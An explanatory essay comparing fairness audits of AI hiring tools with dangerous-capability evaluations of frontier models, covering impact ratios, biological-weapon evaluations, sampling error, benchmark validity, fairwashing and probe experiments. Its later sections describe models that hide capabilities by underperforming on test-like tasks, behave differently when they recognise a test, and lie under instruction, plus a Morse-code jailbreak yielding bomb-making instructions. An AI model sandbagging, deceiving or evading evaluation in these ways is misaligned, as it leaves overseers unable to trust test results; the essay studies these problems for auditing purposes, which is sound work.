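# Fairness Audits and Dangerous-Capability Evaluations of AI: What They Share and Where They Compete

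## What the two kinds of test are and which parts they could share

A fairness audit, also called a bias audit, tests whether an AI system's outputs or errors differ between groups such as sexes or races. A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model can do, or help someone do, something that could cause mass harm, such as building a biological weapon. Employers, regulators and civil-rights researchers deal mostly with fairness audits. Dangerous-capability evaluations mainly involve frontier developers (the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models), a few specialist nonprofits and some governments. In both cases, the tester has to find out what a system does when the company that built it knows more about it and has an interest in the result. The same laws, auditors and access arrangements might therefore serve both, but money and staff spent on one may leave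 less for the other.

The two kinds of test are easier to understand from examples than from their names. *Assessing AI* (Bogen, 2025), a survey for the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil-liberties nonprofit, found that people use "auditing", "red-teaming", "evaluation" and "assurance" interchangeably in some places and as distinct terms in others.

### A fairness audit of a hiring tool

Suppose an employer uses software to decide which applicants get an interview. One hundred men and one hundred women apply, and the software selects 30 of the men and 21 of the women. A group's selection rate is the number selected divided by the number who applied, so the rates are 0.30 for men and 0.21 for women. A group's impact ratio is its selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group, so the ratio for women is 0.21 / 0.30 = 0.70.

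The usual standard for that number in the United States is the four-fifths rule. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2024), federal enforcement agencies generally treat a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact, which means the procedure puts the group at a substantial disadvantage. This tool fails because its ratio of 0.70 is below 0.80. It would have passed with 24 women instead of 21. The four-fifths threshold is a rule of thumb for deciding which cases deserve a closer look.

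Computer scientists often use the demographic parity gap instead, which is the difference between the two selection rates. Here it is 0.30 − 0.21 = 0.09, or nine percentage points. The two measures can lead to opposite conclusions. A tool that selects 90% of men and 81% of women has the same nine-point gap, but its impact ratio is 0.90, so it passes the four-fifths rule. A tool that selects 10% of men and 1% of women also has a nine-point gap, but its impact ratio is 0.10, so it fails. An auditor who picks the measure after seeing the results can often determine whether the tool passes. This is one reason to follow Bogen's recommendation that evaluators define the worrying range before they run the test.

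Neither measure requires the auditor to know which applicants were qualified, but an audit of errors does. It might compare the share of qualified women the tool rejected with the share of qualified men it rejected. Employers rarely find out how the applicants they rejected would have done in the job.

This practice predates the software it is now used to test. The four-fifths rule comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) and other federal agencies adopted on August 25, 1978 (EEOC, *Uniform Employee Selection Guidelines Interpretation and Clarification*). Academics and journalists applied similar comparisons to algorithms in the 2010s. Today employers and software vendors run these audits themselves or hire outsiders, sometimes because a law such as New York City's requires them to.

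### A dangerous-capability evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.1

In September 2026 the frontier developer Anthropic released one model in two configurations. Claude Fable 5.1 went to the general public and has safeguards that block certain requests in biology and cybersecurity. Claude Mythos 5.1 has looser safeguards and went only to vetted people and organizations. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), published with the model, describes in unusual detail how the company tested for chemical and biological weapons risk.

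The evaluation starts from a threat scenario, and Anthropic uses two. In the first, called CB-1, the model gives significant help to people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, who want to make and use a known weapon. In the second, CB-2, a well-resourced team is trying to develop a novel weapon, and the model takes the place of one of the few world-leading specialists the team would otherwise have to recruit.

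Testers can't check these scenarios by building a weapon, so they need tasks that cover parts of the work. For CB-1, Anthropic used two long virology tasks about planning how to acquire a pathogen, a multiple-choice virology test with images, and a task in which the model designs DNA fragments that could get past gene synthesis companies' screening. For CB-2, it worked with Dyno Therapeutics, a biotechnology company. In one task, the model received RNA sequences with unexplained scores and had to predict the scores of other sequences, then design new ones that would score well. Dyno had already given that task to 57 people from the top of the US labor market for machine learning in biology. In the other task, the model predicted which modified shells of a harmless virus would assemble correctly. Anthropic also had specialists in chemical and biological defense develop catastrophic scenarios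 with the model's help and rate how much it had added. In a separate 16-hour exercise, five biologists, each paired with an expert in language models, worked with the model on protecting crops from an engineered fungus.

Elicitation is an evaluator's effort to get the best performance a model is capable of. Evaluators need it because a model that refuses a question gets the same low score as one that doesn't know the answer. For the expert sessions and several of the CB-1 scores, Anthropic therefore used a "helpful-only" version from earlier in training, without the usual safeguards. The experts generally used it with web search and research tools. In a variant of the RNA task, Anthropic also gave the model eight graded reports from an older model's attempts, and 24 hours instead of two. The helpful-only version still refused or underperformed on a small fraction of tasks, which Anthropic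 judged too few to change its conclusions.

It is hard to say when elicitation has gone far enough. The relevant comparison is with what a determined attacker would try, but developers do not always make it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one developer's safety framework 50% on this point. The developer listed prompt engineering, fine-tuning (further training on chosen examples) and tool use, but offered no evidence that these matched the efforts of a real threat actor.

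The next part is the capability threshold, the level of ability at which the developer has said it will treat a model as dangerous. Anthropic sets a benchmark for each automated task and then makes an overall judgment. Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87 on the two long virology tasks, where the benchmark was 0.80. It scored 0.58 on the virology test, where human experts had averaged 0.221. On the DNA task, it met all the criteria for only one of ten pathogens, while even the "low concern" level requires all ten. Anthropic concluded that the model may have crossed the CB-1 threshold and treated it as though it had.

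The CB-2 result is more instructive, because the model did well on those tests too, yet Anthropic decided that it had not crossed the threshold. On the RNA task, its average performance passed the lower of Anthropic's two benchmarks, the 75th percentile of the human participants, but not the higher one, the best participant's result. On the viral shells, it passed the only benchmark by doing better from its own knowledge than a simple application of a specialized protein model. Anthropic based its decision mainly on what the human testers reported. Biology experts gave the model a median of 2 for the help it provided, on a scale from 0 to 4 where 2 means saving an expert meaningful time. They and other participants found that it rarely came up with new ideas, and that it reassured users about obstacles until someone challenged it. The CB-2 threshold is a description in words, and people weigh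 the scores as evidence when deciding whether the description fits. An employer who computes an impact ratio of 0.70 has much less room for interpretation. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a commentary on the next version's system card, agreed that the newer model had not crossed CB-2 either, but complained that Anthropic had not made clear what higher number would have triggered it.

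Anthropic used these results to decide how to release the model. Because of the CB-1 finding, it deployed classifiers that block dangerous exchanges in real time, controls on who can get an exemption from them, a bug bounty for people who find ways around them, and security against theft of the model's weights. It also restricted some research biology that has both peaceful and harmful uses, although the model had not crossed CB-2. In November, Anthropic again offered Fable to everyone and Mythos to approved organizations (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

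Dangerous-capability evaluations are only a few years old. In an early case, OpenAI let the group now called METR test GPT-4 before its release in March 2023. Developers still run most of these evaluations in-house, but METR and other outside groups test for particular risks, and governments run some as well. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a test in which the UK AI Security Institute ran Claude Mythos 5 through a hacking challenge 43 times to measure its cyber capabilities.

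### Where the two tests differ

A fairness audit measures a difference between groups, while a capability evaluation tries to find the most a model can do, so the two may require testing different versions of a system. Someone auditing a hiring tool wants to test it on ordinary applicants, exactly as the employer runs it, because different settings could change how it treats men relative to women. A capability evaluator wants to test the model at its strongest, which may mean a version that no customer will ever use. A poorly done capability evaluation will usually underestimate the danger, whereas mistakes in a fairness audit can make the difference between groups look larger or smaller than it is.

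The hiring tool is already in use, and its past decisions are on file. A frontier model is often unreleased when evaluators test it, so they depend on the developer for access and time, and they have no record of real use to study. Some fairness tests are also run before release, as when Anthropic tested Mythos 5.1 with the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering, a set of questions designed to reveal reliance on stereotypes. But such a benchmark cannot show what happens when a particular employer uses the system to screen a particular pool of applicants.

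Harm from a biased hiring tool is spread over many decisions. If the tool in the example screened 10,000 women a year at the same rates, 900 fewer of them would get interviews than if it selected women at the men's rate. No single rejection may look suspicious, but anyone who can get the records can calculate the total. With a biological weapon, the worry is one rare event, and there is no comparable set of past cases to count. Evaluators have to rely on a threat scenario where hiring auditors would use data, and if the scenario is wrong, good scores on its tasks provide little reassurance.

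Fairness auditors can also measure against a legal definition of discrimination, whereas developers often set the thresholds in capability evaluations themselves. Title VII of the US Civil Rights Act of 1964 supports two theories of discrimination, which the law firm Ogletree Deakins distinguishes by intent. Disparate treatment is intentional. Disparate impact is the use of a neutral-looking practice that disproportionately harms a protected group, and it can be unlawful without proof of intent. An employer whose tool has a low impact ratio can still defend the tool by showing that it is job-related and consistent with business necessity. Developers can revise their own thresholds. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026), for example, includes updated thresholds for novel weapons and for the automation of AI research.

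This contrast was sharper a year ago. In June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) advised the EEOC that the agency's reading of disparate impact, including the Uniform Guidelines, is unconstitutional. According to the Justice Department's summary, the Guidelines pressured employers to discriminate by race to avoid liability for unequal outcomes. The EEOC has moved to rescind its part of the Guidelines. It projects final action in November 2026 and an effective date in January 2027, according to an article in the National Law Review, which notes that other agencies could keep applying their versions. However, Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII in 1991, and an executive-branch opinion does not repeal a statute. Experts interviewed for *Disparate Impact Shift Puts HR in a Compliance ‘Gray Area’* (Maurer, 2026) advised employers to keep doing adverse-impact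 analysis. The legal wrong is still better defined than anything on the catastrophic side, but the federal agency best placed to enforce it is becoming less willing to do so.

### Three kinds of access

How much an auditor can learn depends heavily on the access the company gives them. With black-box access, the auditor can only send inputs and read outputs. For example, they can submit pairs of job applications that are identical except that one has a man's name and the other a woman's. White-box access adds the model's internals, such as its weights (the numbers it learned in training) and its activations (the values it computes while producing an answer). An auditor who can change the weights can also fine-tune the model, which is one way to get past refusals. Outside-the-box access means information about the model, such as training data, internal test results, logs and staff accounts.

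An auditor can calculate the impact ratio in the hiring example from the employer's records of who applied, who was selected and which group each person belonged to, without any contact with the software. This is outside-the-box access. As part of the outside testing of Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) assessed whether the model could do AI research. It relied primarily on background knowledge and on what Anthropic told it: scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a member of staff. METR supplemented this with ten business days of black-box access, with the model's reasoning visible. In both cases the auditor has to trust information from the company under examination or find some way to check it.

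The three labels describe the type of access, not the version of the system being accessed. A developer can give an outsider black-box access to a helpful-only model, and the outsider will then learn far more about dangerous capabilities than from black-box access to the public product.

### The parts they might share

Seven parts appear in both fairness audits and dangerous-capability evaluations, including red-teaming and legal hooks. In red-teaming, testers deliberately try to make a system produce harmful or faulty output. A legal hook is a provision in law that an auditor or regulator can use to obtain a test, a document, access or a report.

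| Part | In a fairness audit | In a dangerous-capability evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Selection records, or a way to submit test applications | An unreleased model, ideally also without its safeguards |
| Software | Programs that run many cases and compare groups | Programs that run long tasks, supply tools and grade results |
| Documents | Training data, intended use, earlier audit results | Internal test results, threat scenarios, descriptions of safeguards |
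| Red-teaming | Attempts to draw out stereotyped or unequal treatment | Attempts to get real help toward a weapon or a cyberattack |
| Incident reports | Complaints from people whom the system turned down | Reports of misuse, or of a model acting outside its limits |
| Auditors | Statisticians, social scientists, employment lawyers | Biologists, security specialists, machine-learning engineers |
| Legal hooks | Discrimination law and bias-audit laws | Laws on frontier developers, such as California's and the EU's |

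Tests that share a name in the left-hand column may not share much work. Bogen points out, for example, that red-teamers looking for unforeseen harms should be a broad, varied group, free to test what they choose, while a test of particular safeguards may go better with specialists who know what they are trying to extract. Testing how a chatbot treats different users resembles the open-ended kind of red-teaming, and most weapons testing resembles the specialist kind. A company could use the same contracts and secure connection for both and still need two groups of testers.

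Rules on assessor independence look easier to share, because the problem is nearly the same for both kinds of test. Bogen ranks assessments by how much control the company keeps over which systems the assessors examine, what they may ask and what they may publish. These criteria apply to hiring audits and virology evaluations alike. METR (2026) was not paid for testing Mythos 5.2 before its release, but Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR signed off on it. A bias auditor whose client is the employer may work under a similar arrangement, and a rule giving auditors final control over their own findings could cover both.

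## Theory: sampling error, valid measures and audits that can be gamed

The hiring tool in the earlier example selected 30 of 100 men and 21 of 100 women. A fairness auditor needs to know how much of that nine-point gap could be luck before anyone acts on it. A capability evaluator who has watched a model fail 100 times has a similar question about the failures. Both can use the same probability theory, but the fairness auditor can draw a much firmer conclusion from the result.

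### Sampling error in a gap between two groups

Suppose the tool selects each man with some unknown probability p₁ and each woman with probability p₂, independently of the others. One yes-or-no decision has variance p(1 − p), and the average of n such decisions has variance p(1 − p)/n. The variance of a difference between two independent averages is the sum of their variances. The standard error, which is the typical distance between the measured gap and the true one, is the square root of that sum:

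SE = √[ p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂ ]

With 100 people in each group, the standard error is √(0.00210 + 0.00166), or about 0.061, so the gap of 0.09 is about 1.5 standard errors. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, from −0.03 to 0.21, so it includes zero. With 1,000 people in each group and the same selection rates, the standard error falls to 0.019. The gap is then about 4.6 standard errors, and the interval runs from 0.05 to 0.13. The gap becomes statistically significant at about 180 people per group.

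An auditor with every record from last year knows that year's gap exactly. The standard error matters for the further claim that the tool would treat next year's applicants the same way.

Capability scores need margins of error too. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) found that a model called CWM correctly answered 78.1% of 1,273 multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology, plus or minus 2.3 points. Llama 4 Maverick, a model from Meta, scored 86.4%, plus or minus 1.8. Applying the formula to a single rate reproduces both margins, and the difference between the models is far too large to be due to chance. The same software can therefore calculate error bars for fairness audits and capability evaluations.

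The formula assumes independent observations, but AI tests often ask the same question several times or ask many questions about one passage. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends clustered standard errors, which treat related questions as a group. According to *evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for these calculations, clustered errors can be more than three times the usual ones. Suppose a fairness auditor wrote 1,000 test applications per group from a few templates, and clustering tripled the standard error. The gap would again be 1.5 standard errors, as if the auditor had sent about 110 independent applications per group.

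### What zero successes can show

In dangerous-capability work the model often never succeeds at all, and then the formula breaks down. A success rate of zero gives a standard error of zero, as if ten failures proved that the eleventh attempt would fail too. Statisticians use the rule of three instead. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of n failures in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

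(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended that doctors who had not yet seen a disastrous complication use this rule for samples above 30.

After 300 failed attempts, the bound on the harm's rate is 1%. Lowering it to one in a million takes three million failed attempts. *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs* (2025) points out that unsafe outputs this rare go unseen when a tester samples, say, ten responses per prompt. A theorem in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) states more generally that if the harm is rare enough relative to the number of trials the tester can run, a count of zero cannot be informative evidence of safety. For example, a model that produces the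 harm once in 10,000 attempts has about a 90% chance of getting through 1,000 independent attempts without producing it, so a clean result barely distinguishes it from a safe model. The tester can sometimes get around this with a stricter scoring rule that also counts borderline outputs, which makes the event more common.

Even three million failed attempts would not show what happens with a method nobody tried. Let p(s) be the model's success rate under strategy s, a particular combination of prompts, tools, fine-tuning and computing time. The rule of three bounds p(s) for the strategies tested, but the evaluator wants to know the largest p(s) among all the strategies a determined attacker might find, which could be much higher. A bound can apply to very narrow conditions. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026), for example, shows separate intervals for a single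 prompt at two settings of temperature, which controls how random the model's output is. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) describes a system that consistently gave bomb-making instructions when asked in Morse code. People discovered this only after the system's release, and no number of failed requests in plain English would have revealed it.

Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) concedes that a model's performance can always be improved in some way, so there is no clear point at which elicitation is complete. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) proposes handling this by treating results as lower bounds on capability and keeping a safety margin. That seems right, although a lower bound doesn't determine how large the margin should be. In medicine, where the problem is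 milder, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises reviewers who find no reported side effects to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked, as well as how many patients they studied.

A fairness gap is easier to measure because it is an average over a population the auditor can usually identify, such as the people who apply for a job. More records bring the estimate closer to the truth, and no hidden way of applying would reveal a different gap. Fairness auditors do face the harder problem if they ask whether a tool disadvantages any subgroup at all. Every combination of race, sex, age and disability then needs its own sample, although auditors can at least list the subgroups.

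### Whether the test measures the right thing

CWM's margin of 2.3 points describes how precisely the test measured its score on questions like these. Construct validity concerns whether a test measures what it is said to measure, in this case an ability to help build a weapon. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) brought the idea from the social sciences into work on algorithmic fairness. It distinguishes a construct, such as a patient's need for care, from its operationalization, the observable quantity that stands in for it.

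Their clearest example comes from US healthcare, where models are used to select patients for programs that offer extra help. Many of these models measure need by the cost of a patient's care. But Black patients had often had less access to care, so less had been spent on them than on equally sick white patients. Only 18% of the patients one such model selected were Black. A larger sample would have made the estimate of cost more precise, but cost would still have been a poor measure of need.

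Jacobs and Wallach separate validity from reliability, which is whether repeated measurements agree. A New York teacher scored 6 out of 100 on a measure of teacher effectiveness one year and 96 the next, though his teaching is unlikely to have changed that much. They divide validity into seven aspects, three of which are especially useful for AI tests: content validity (whether the test covers the construct and nothing else), convergent validity (whether it agrees with other good measures of the same construct) and predictive validity (whether it predicts related outcomes outside the test).

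CrowS-Pairs, a benchmark for social bias, has problems with content validity. It consists of pairs of sentences that differ mainly in the group they mention, and it tests whether a language model assigns a higher probability to the more stereotyped sentence. The survey *Bias and Fairness in Large Language Models* (2023) describes a critique that found nearly half of the items in CrowS-Pairs and three similar datasets were ambiguous about which stereotype they captured. CrowS-Pairs now carries a warning about the reliability of its data.

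CWM's biology score comes from the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark, or WMDP. *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024) introduced 4,157 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, which experts wrote at a cost of more than $200,000. To avoid publishing dangerous information, they asked about its precursors, neighbors and components, so the benchmark is a proxy by design. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues found that some questions can be answered without the knowledge they are meant to test. Always choosing the longest answer gets 46% of the biology questions right, compared with 25% for random guessing. They also removed every biology question that three other models could answer from the choices alone, which cut the set by nearly a third, to 868.

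The same researchers were comparing ways to keep biothreat knowledge out of a model, and they rewrote the test so that the model had to judge each answer separately. The ranking of the methods depended on the format. A method that scrambles the model's processing of harmful text did slightly better on multiple choice, while removing the relevant text from the training data did slightly better on the rewritten version. This is a problem of convergent validity, because two versions of one test should agree about which model knows less.

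Predictive validity matters most for a claim about weapons, and here the evidence is mixed. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave novices biology problems to solve on a computer. Those with access to language models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). But in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), a randomized trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory, help from models made no significant difference to completing a core set of tasks. The results may differ because written problems don't test the hands-on skill that lab work requires. However, the trial used models from mid-2025, and with only 153 participants it could have missed a real effect. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), it is unclear whether chemical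 and biological evaluations underestimate or overestimate the risk.

These weaknesses are common in AI testing. For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. Only 53.4% of the articles offered any evidence that the benchmark was valid, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Most articles defined what they were measuring, but the reviewers judged 47.8% of those definitions to be contested, such as that of "harmlessness". Those judgments are somewhat uncertain, because pairs of reviewers who read the same article agreed only moderately.

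Fairness audits and dangerous-capability evaluations could therefore realistically share a checklist for validity. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, propose one framework from the social sciences for measuring AI capabilities, behaviors and impacts. Under it, a fairness auditor would have to state which idea of fairness the test uses, and a weapons evaluator would have to state which part of the threat scenario a task represents. The two need different expertise to do this. Jacobs and Wallach argue that many disputes about fairness metrics are disputes about values, which more data can't resolve. The open questions about WMDP are mostly factual, but answering them may require laboratory trials.

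### Companies that change their answers for the auditor

Audit manipulation means making a system look better under test than it is in use. Researchers call it fairwashing when a company fakes fairness. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 Reuters report that Meta tracked the search terms Japanese regulators used to look for scam advertisements. Meta then ran the same searches and deleted what they turned up, so the regulators saw a cleaner site.

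Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing*, prove that an auditor cannot catch this from the answers alone. In their setting the auditor has black-box access through a single interface, which the company controls, and the company knows the queries and the fairness test. The proof goes as follows:

1. The company runs the auditor's queries through its real model and calculates the result. If the model passes, it returns the real answers.
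2. If the model fails, the company looks for another set of answers to the same queries that would pass.
3. If no such set exists, every possible company would fail on these queries, so the audit was never able to tell fair from unfair.
4. If one does exist, the company returns it. A model that really is fair could have given exactly the same answers, so nothing in them reveals the switch.

Asking more questions reduces sampling error but doesn't help here, because the company can repeat the procedure for any number of questions.

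Godinot and colleagues calculate the minimum number of answers the company must change, which may be small. Changing one answer moves one group's selection rate by 1 divided by the size of that group, so it closes the gap by at most 1/n, where n is the size of the smaller group. To reduce a gap d to a permitted level ε, the company must change at least (d − ε) × n answers. In the version of the hiring audit with 1,000 people per group, the tool would satisfy the four-fifths rule if it selected 240 women instead of 210, which would reduce the gap from 0.09 to 0.06. The company needs to change (0.09 − 0.06) × 1,000 = 30 answers out of 2,000. With 100 people per group, it needs to change three.

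The auditor's best defense is information the company doesn't control. The auditor might plant "canaries", queries whose real answers they already know, perhaps because they got them earlier as an ordinary customer. If the company changes a fraction f of its answers and can't recognize the canaries, the probability that all k canaries come back unchanged is (1 − f)ᵏ. In the larger hiring audit, f is 30/2,000, or 1.5%, so 20 canaries give the auditor only about a 26% chance of catching the company. By the rule of three again, a 95% chance takes about 200.

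Keeping parts of an audit secret matters as much as sample size. In *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge*, Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues (2025) consider an auditor who checks whether a company's answers are plausible as well as fair, for instance by comparing them with a labeled dataset. They prove that a company that knows the check can choose answers that pass both tests, provided that such answers exist, so the dataset has to stay private. Godinot and colleagues also suggest having the company answer a much larger set of questions, while using cryptography to hide which ones the auditor will count. To cheat, the company then has to falsify many more answers, which makes it easier to catch.

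### Models that respond differently under test

A model can also behave differently when its input looks like a test, even if no one at the company intended it. The auditor then faces the same problem, because the proof above depends only on the difference between the model's behavior under test and in use.

Gao and Kreiss (2025), in *Measuring Bias or Measuring the Task*, looked for this effect in bias tests of six open models. They varied whether a prompt contained instructions typical of an evaluation and whether it mentioned gender, and recorded which pronouns each model preferred for a person with, say, long hair. In roughly half the cases, changing the framing changed the preferred pronoun. Prompts that resembled bias tests produced more "they" and less "he". Small changes to prompts from earlier studies often changed or even reversed the bias those studies had found. These shifts may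 not all be due to test recognition, because some of the altered prompts ask a different question, requesting a "gendered pronoun" where the original requested a "word". Gao and Kreiss define a "testing mode" as a shift in behavior and make no claim about a distinct state inside the model.

Dangerous-capability evaluations are in one respect easier to game than fairness audits. A model can hide a capability by doing badly on each task that looks like a test, one task at a time, whereas faking a selection rate requires coordinating answers across many applicants. The defenses are also weaker. A canary works because the auditor knows what the hiring tool told a real customer. With an unreleased model, the auditor may know the right answer to a virology question but doesn't know how the model would have answered it outside a test. Hiding which questions count also helps little if they all look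 like test questions.

Collecting several kinds of evidence may not solve it either. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* considers a model that adopts a single strategy once it infers that it is under test. That strategy then shapes all the evidence, which limits what even the combined sources can reveal. Making tests resemble ordinary use would help in both fields. So would looking inside the model, since Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, found that access matters more for detecting manipulation than for estimating a fairness gap. Unlike a company that is fairwashing, a company worried that its model recognizes tests has a reason to provide that access.

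### What cryptographic proofs can guarantee

Auditors can use cryptography to check some claims without trusting the company or seeing its model. In a zero-knowledge proof, one party convinces another that a statement about secret data is true without revealing the data. The company first publishes a commitment, which ties it to one set of model weights. It then proves that the model with those weights has some property.

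The existing systems prove different things about fairness. Yadav, Roy Chowdhury and colleagues (2024), in *FairProof*, verify a fairness certificate for a confidential neural network. In OATH, the system in *Secure and Confidential Certificates of Online Fairness* (2024), the company commits to a model and a calibration dataset, adjusts the model to meet a fairness metric on that dataset, and proves that it did so correctly. Zhang and Dong (2025), in *FairZK*, derive a mathematical bound on unfairness from the model's weights and summary information about the inputs, and prove that the model satisfies it without relying on a specific dataset.

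If the cryptography is sound, the company can't pass by inventing answers. But the proof doesn't verify its inputs. The calibration data or summary information must describe the real applicants, and the group labels must be accurate. The proof also doesn't show that the metric is the right one, so every question about construct validity remains. Somebody still has to check that the employer runs the sealed model and not another one, which OATH partly addresses by also checking decisions made in deployment. The company also has to cooperate, and Godinot and colleagues note that the method can require a lot of computation.

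For dangerous capabilities, a similar proof could in principle establish that a particular sealed model got a particular score on a fixed set of questions, with stated prompts and settings. This would help outsiders who now have to take a developer's reported score on trust, although the proof would have to work on frontier models, which are far larger than the classifiers that fairness researchers usually work with. It would not show that the model lacks the capability, because it would confirm a low score even if the score came from weak prompting or from a model that did worse because it detected the test. Ruling out a capability would require a claim about every strategy an attacker might use. FairZK can make a general claim about fairness because a bound can be derived from the formula for demographic parity, but there is no such formula for "significant help toward a biological weapon."

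## Experiments: how much access, data and compute each audit needs

Companies often resist letting auditors look inside their models, to protect trade secrets and private information. An auditor without that access might compensate by sending more queries or using more computing power to analyze the answers. Goyal and colleagues tested this in November 2026 and found that whether it works depends heavily on what the auditor is looking for.

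### The resource grid

The auditor in these experiments is a small neural network, or probe. It takes whatever information the auditor has about a model and turns it into a finding, such as an estimate of the gap between two groups. Goyal and colleagues varied three resources:

- Access begins with the model's final output. The next level adds the raw scores or probabilities behind that output, and further levels add the activations of the model's hidden layers (the steps between input and output), starting near the output and working back.
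- Data is the number of queries or transcripts the auditor has.
- Compute is the size of the probe, measured by its number of adjustable parameters.

They trained probes at every combination of access, data and compute, 64 times each with different random seeds, and scored them on held-out cases. Some combinations give equally good audits, and comparing them gives an exchange rate, which is how much more of one resource makes up for having less of another. For example, if 100 queries with only the outputs visible work as well as 50 queries with one hidden layer visible, seeing that layer is worth 50 queries. There is no exchange rate if no number of extra queries can make up for not seeing the layer.

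The fairness task is scored by the average distance between the probe's estimate and the true gap. The other two tasks are scored by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. When the probe is detecting lies, for example, AUROC is the probability that it gives a randomly chosen lie a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen honest reply. Guessing scores 0.50 and perfect separation scores 1. Because AUROC only measures ranking, an auditor whose probe scores 0.90 still has to choose how high a suspicion score must be before they flag a reply. If lies are rare, most of the replies they flag could be honest.

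| Resource | Fairness gap: cut in average error | Manipulation: gain in AUROC | Lies: gain in AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| More access | 0.01 to 0.03 | 0.08 from the raw score, then 0.06, almost 0 and 0.05 from three hidden layers | 0.13 from the first visible hidden layer, 0.01 or less from each later one |
| More data | 0.04 to 0.10 with a large enough probe | Helps up to about 100 queries per model | About 0.17 without hidden layers, 0.06 with them |
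| A larger probe | 0.02 to 0.10 | Little, except for the smallest probes | At most 0.035 |

### Estimating a fairness gap

For the fairness task, Goyal and colleagues trained 1,650 small classifiers on synthetic data. Each classifier took five numbers about a person, one of which recorded which of two groups the person belonged to, and made a yes-or-no prediction. To produce a wide range of gaps, they penalized some classifiers during training for treating the groups differently and rewarded others for it. The probe then estimated a classifier's gap using between 4 and 100 queries, half from each group.

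More queries cut the average error by 0.04 to 0.10 if the probe had at least about 10,000 parameters. More access cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03. The hiring tool in the earlier example had a gap of 0.09. An extra error of 0.10 would make an estimate of that gap useless, but one of 0.01 would rarely matter.

We would expect this from the standard-error formula. A fairness gap is a difference between two averages of the model's outputs, so the outputs already contain the information the auditor needs. For the hiring tool, looking at the hidden layers doesn't add applicants to the sample. A simple count based on two applicants per group would have a standard error of 0.43, and fifty per group would reduce it to 0.087.

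An auditor can also reduce the number of queries by choosing them more carefully. *Audit Me If You Can* (2026) introduces a method for language models that selects queries actively instead of sampling them at random. In two case studies, it needed substantially fewer queries than three simpler sampling methods. Efficient red-teaming methods can't replace it, according to the paper, because they are good at finding harmful outputs but don't estimate a fairness measure. A fairness auditor and a weapons evaluator could both use fewer queries, but they would need different search methods.

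### Detecting altered answers

The second task was to catch a company that alters its answers. Goyal and colleagues trained another 1,500 small classifiers and simulated a company that sometimes answered a query about one person with the model's response to a similar person who received the opposite prediction. When the probe could see only the predictions, its AUROC stayed at about 0.50 however much data or compute it used. This agrees with the fairwashing proof, in which an auditor learns nothing from the answers alone.

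Adding up the average gains from each level of access gives an AUROC of about 0.69 for an auditor with full access. That average includes probes trained on a single query point per model, which performed close to chance, so an auditor with more query points would do better. Adding the first hidden layer helped even when the probe already used the others, probably because that layer is closest to the input and keeps information about the person that later layers lose.

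The access an auditor needs also depends on how carefully the company chooses substitutes. The simulated company chose substitutes for whom the model's confidence was about the same as for the real person. Without that precaution, the auditor could detect substitutions almost perfectly from the raw score alone. The auditor also had no planted canaries, which can catch some substitutions even when only the predictions are visible.

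### Detecting lies, and failing on unfamiliar ones

For the third task, Goyal and colleagues used four open-weight language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters: Mistral, Gemma, Llama and Qwen. The models had answered simple factual questions, such as whether Bishkek is the name of a city, sometimes under instructions to deceive. A reply counted as a lie if the model was told to deceive and gave a wrong answer to a question it answered correctly without those instructions. The probe's input included the question and the reply, but not the instructions.

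Average AUROC was higher with 100 transcripts and one hidden layer (0.92) than with 3,000 transcripts, the most tested, and no hidden layers (0.90). On Mistral, though, more data could make up for the missing layer. There, 1,000 transcripts with word probabilities (0.856) did about as well as 100 with one hidden layer (0.849), so the layer replaced roughly 900 transcripts. On Qwen, even 3,000 transcripts with word probabilities reached only 0.884, against 0.983 for 100 with the layer. A regulator who based an access requirement on tests of Mistral would therefore get it wrong for Qwen.

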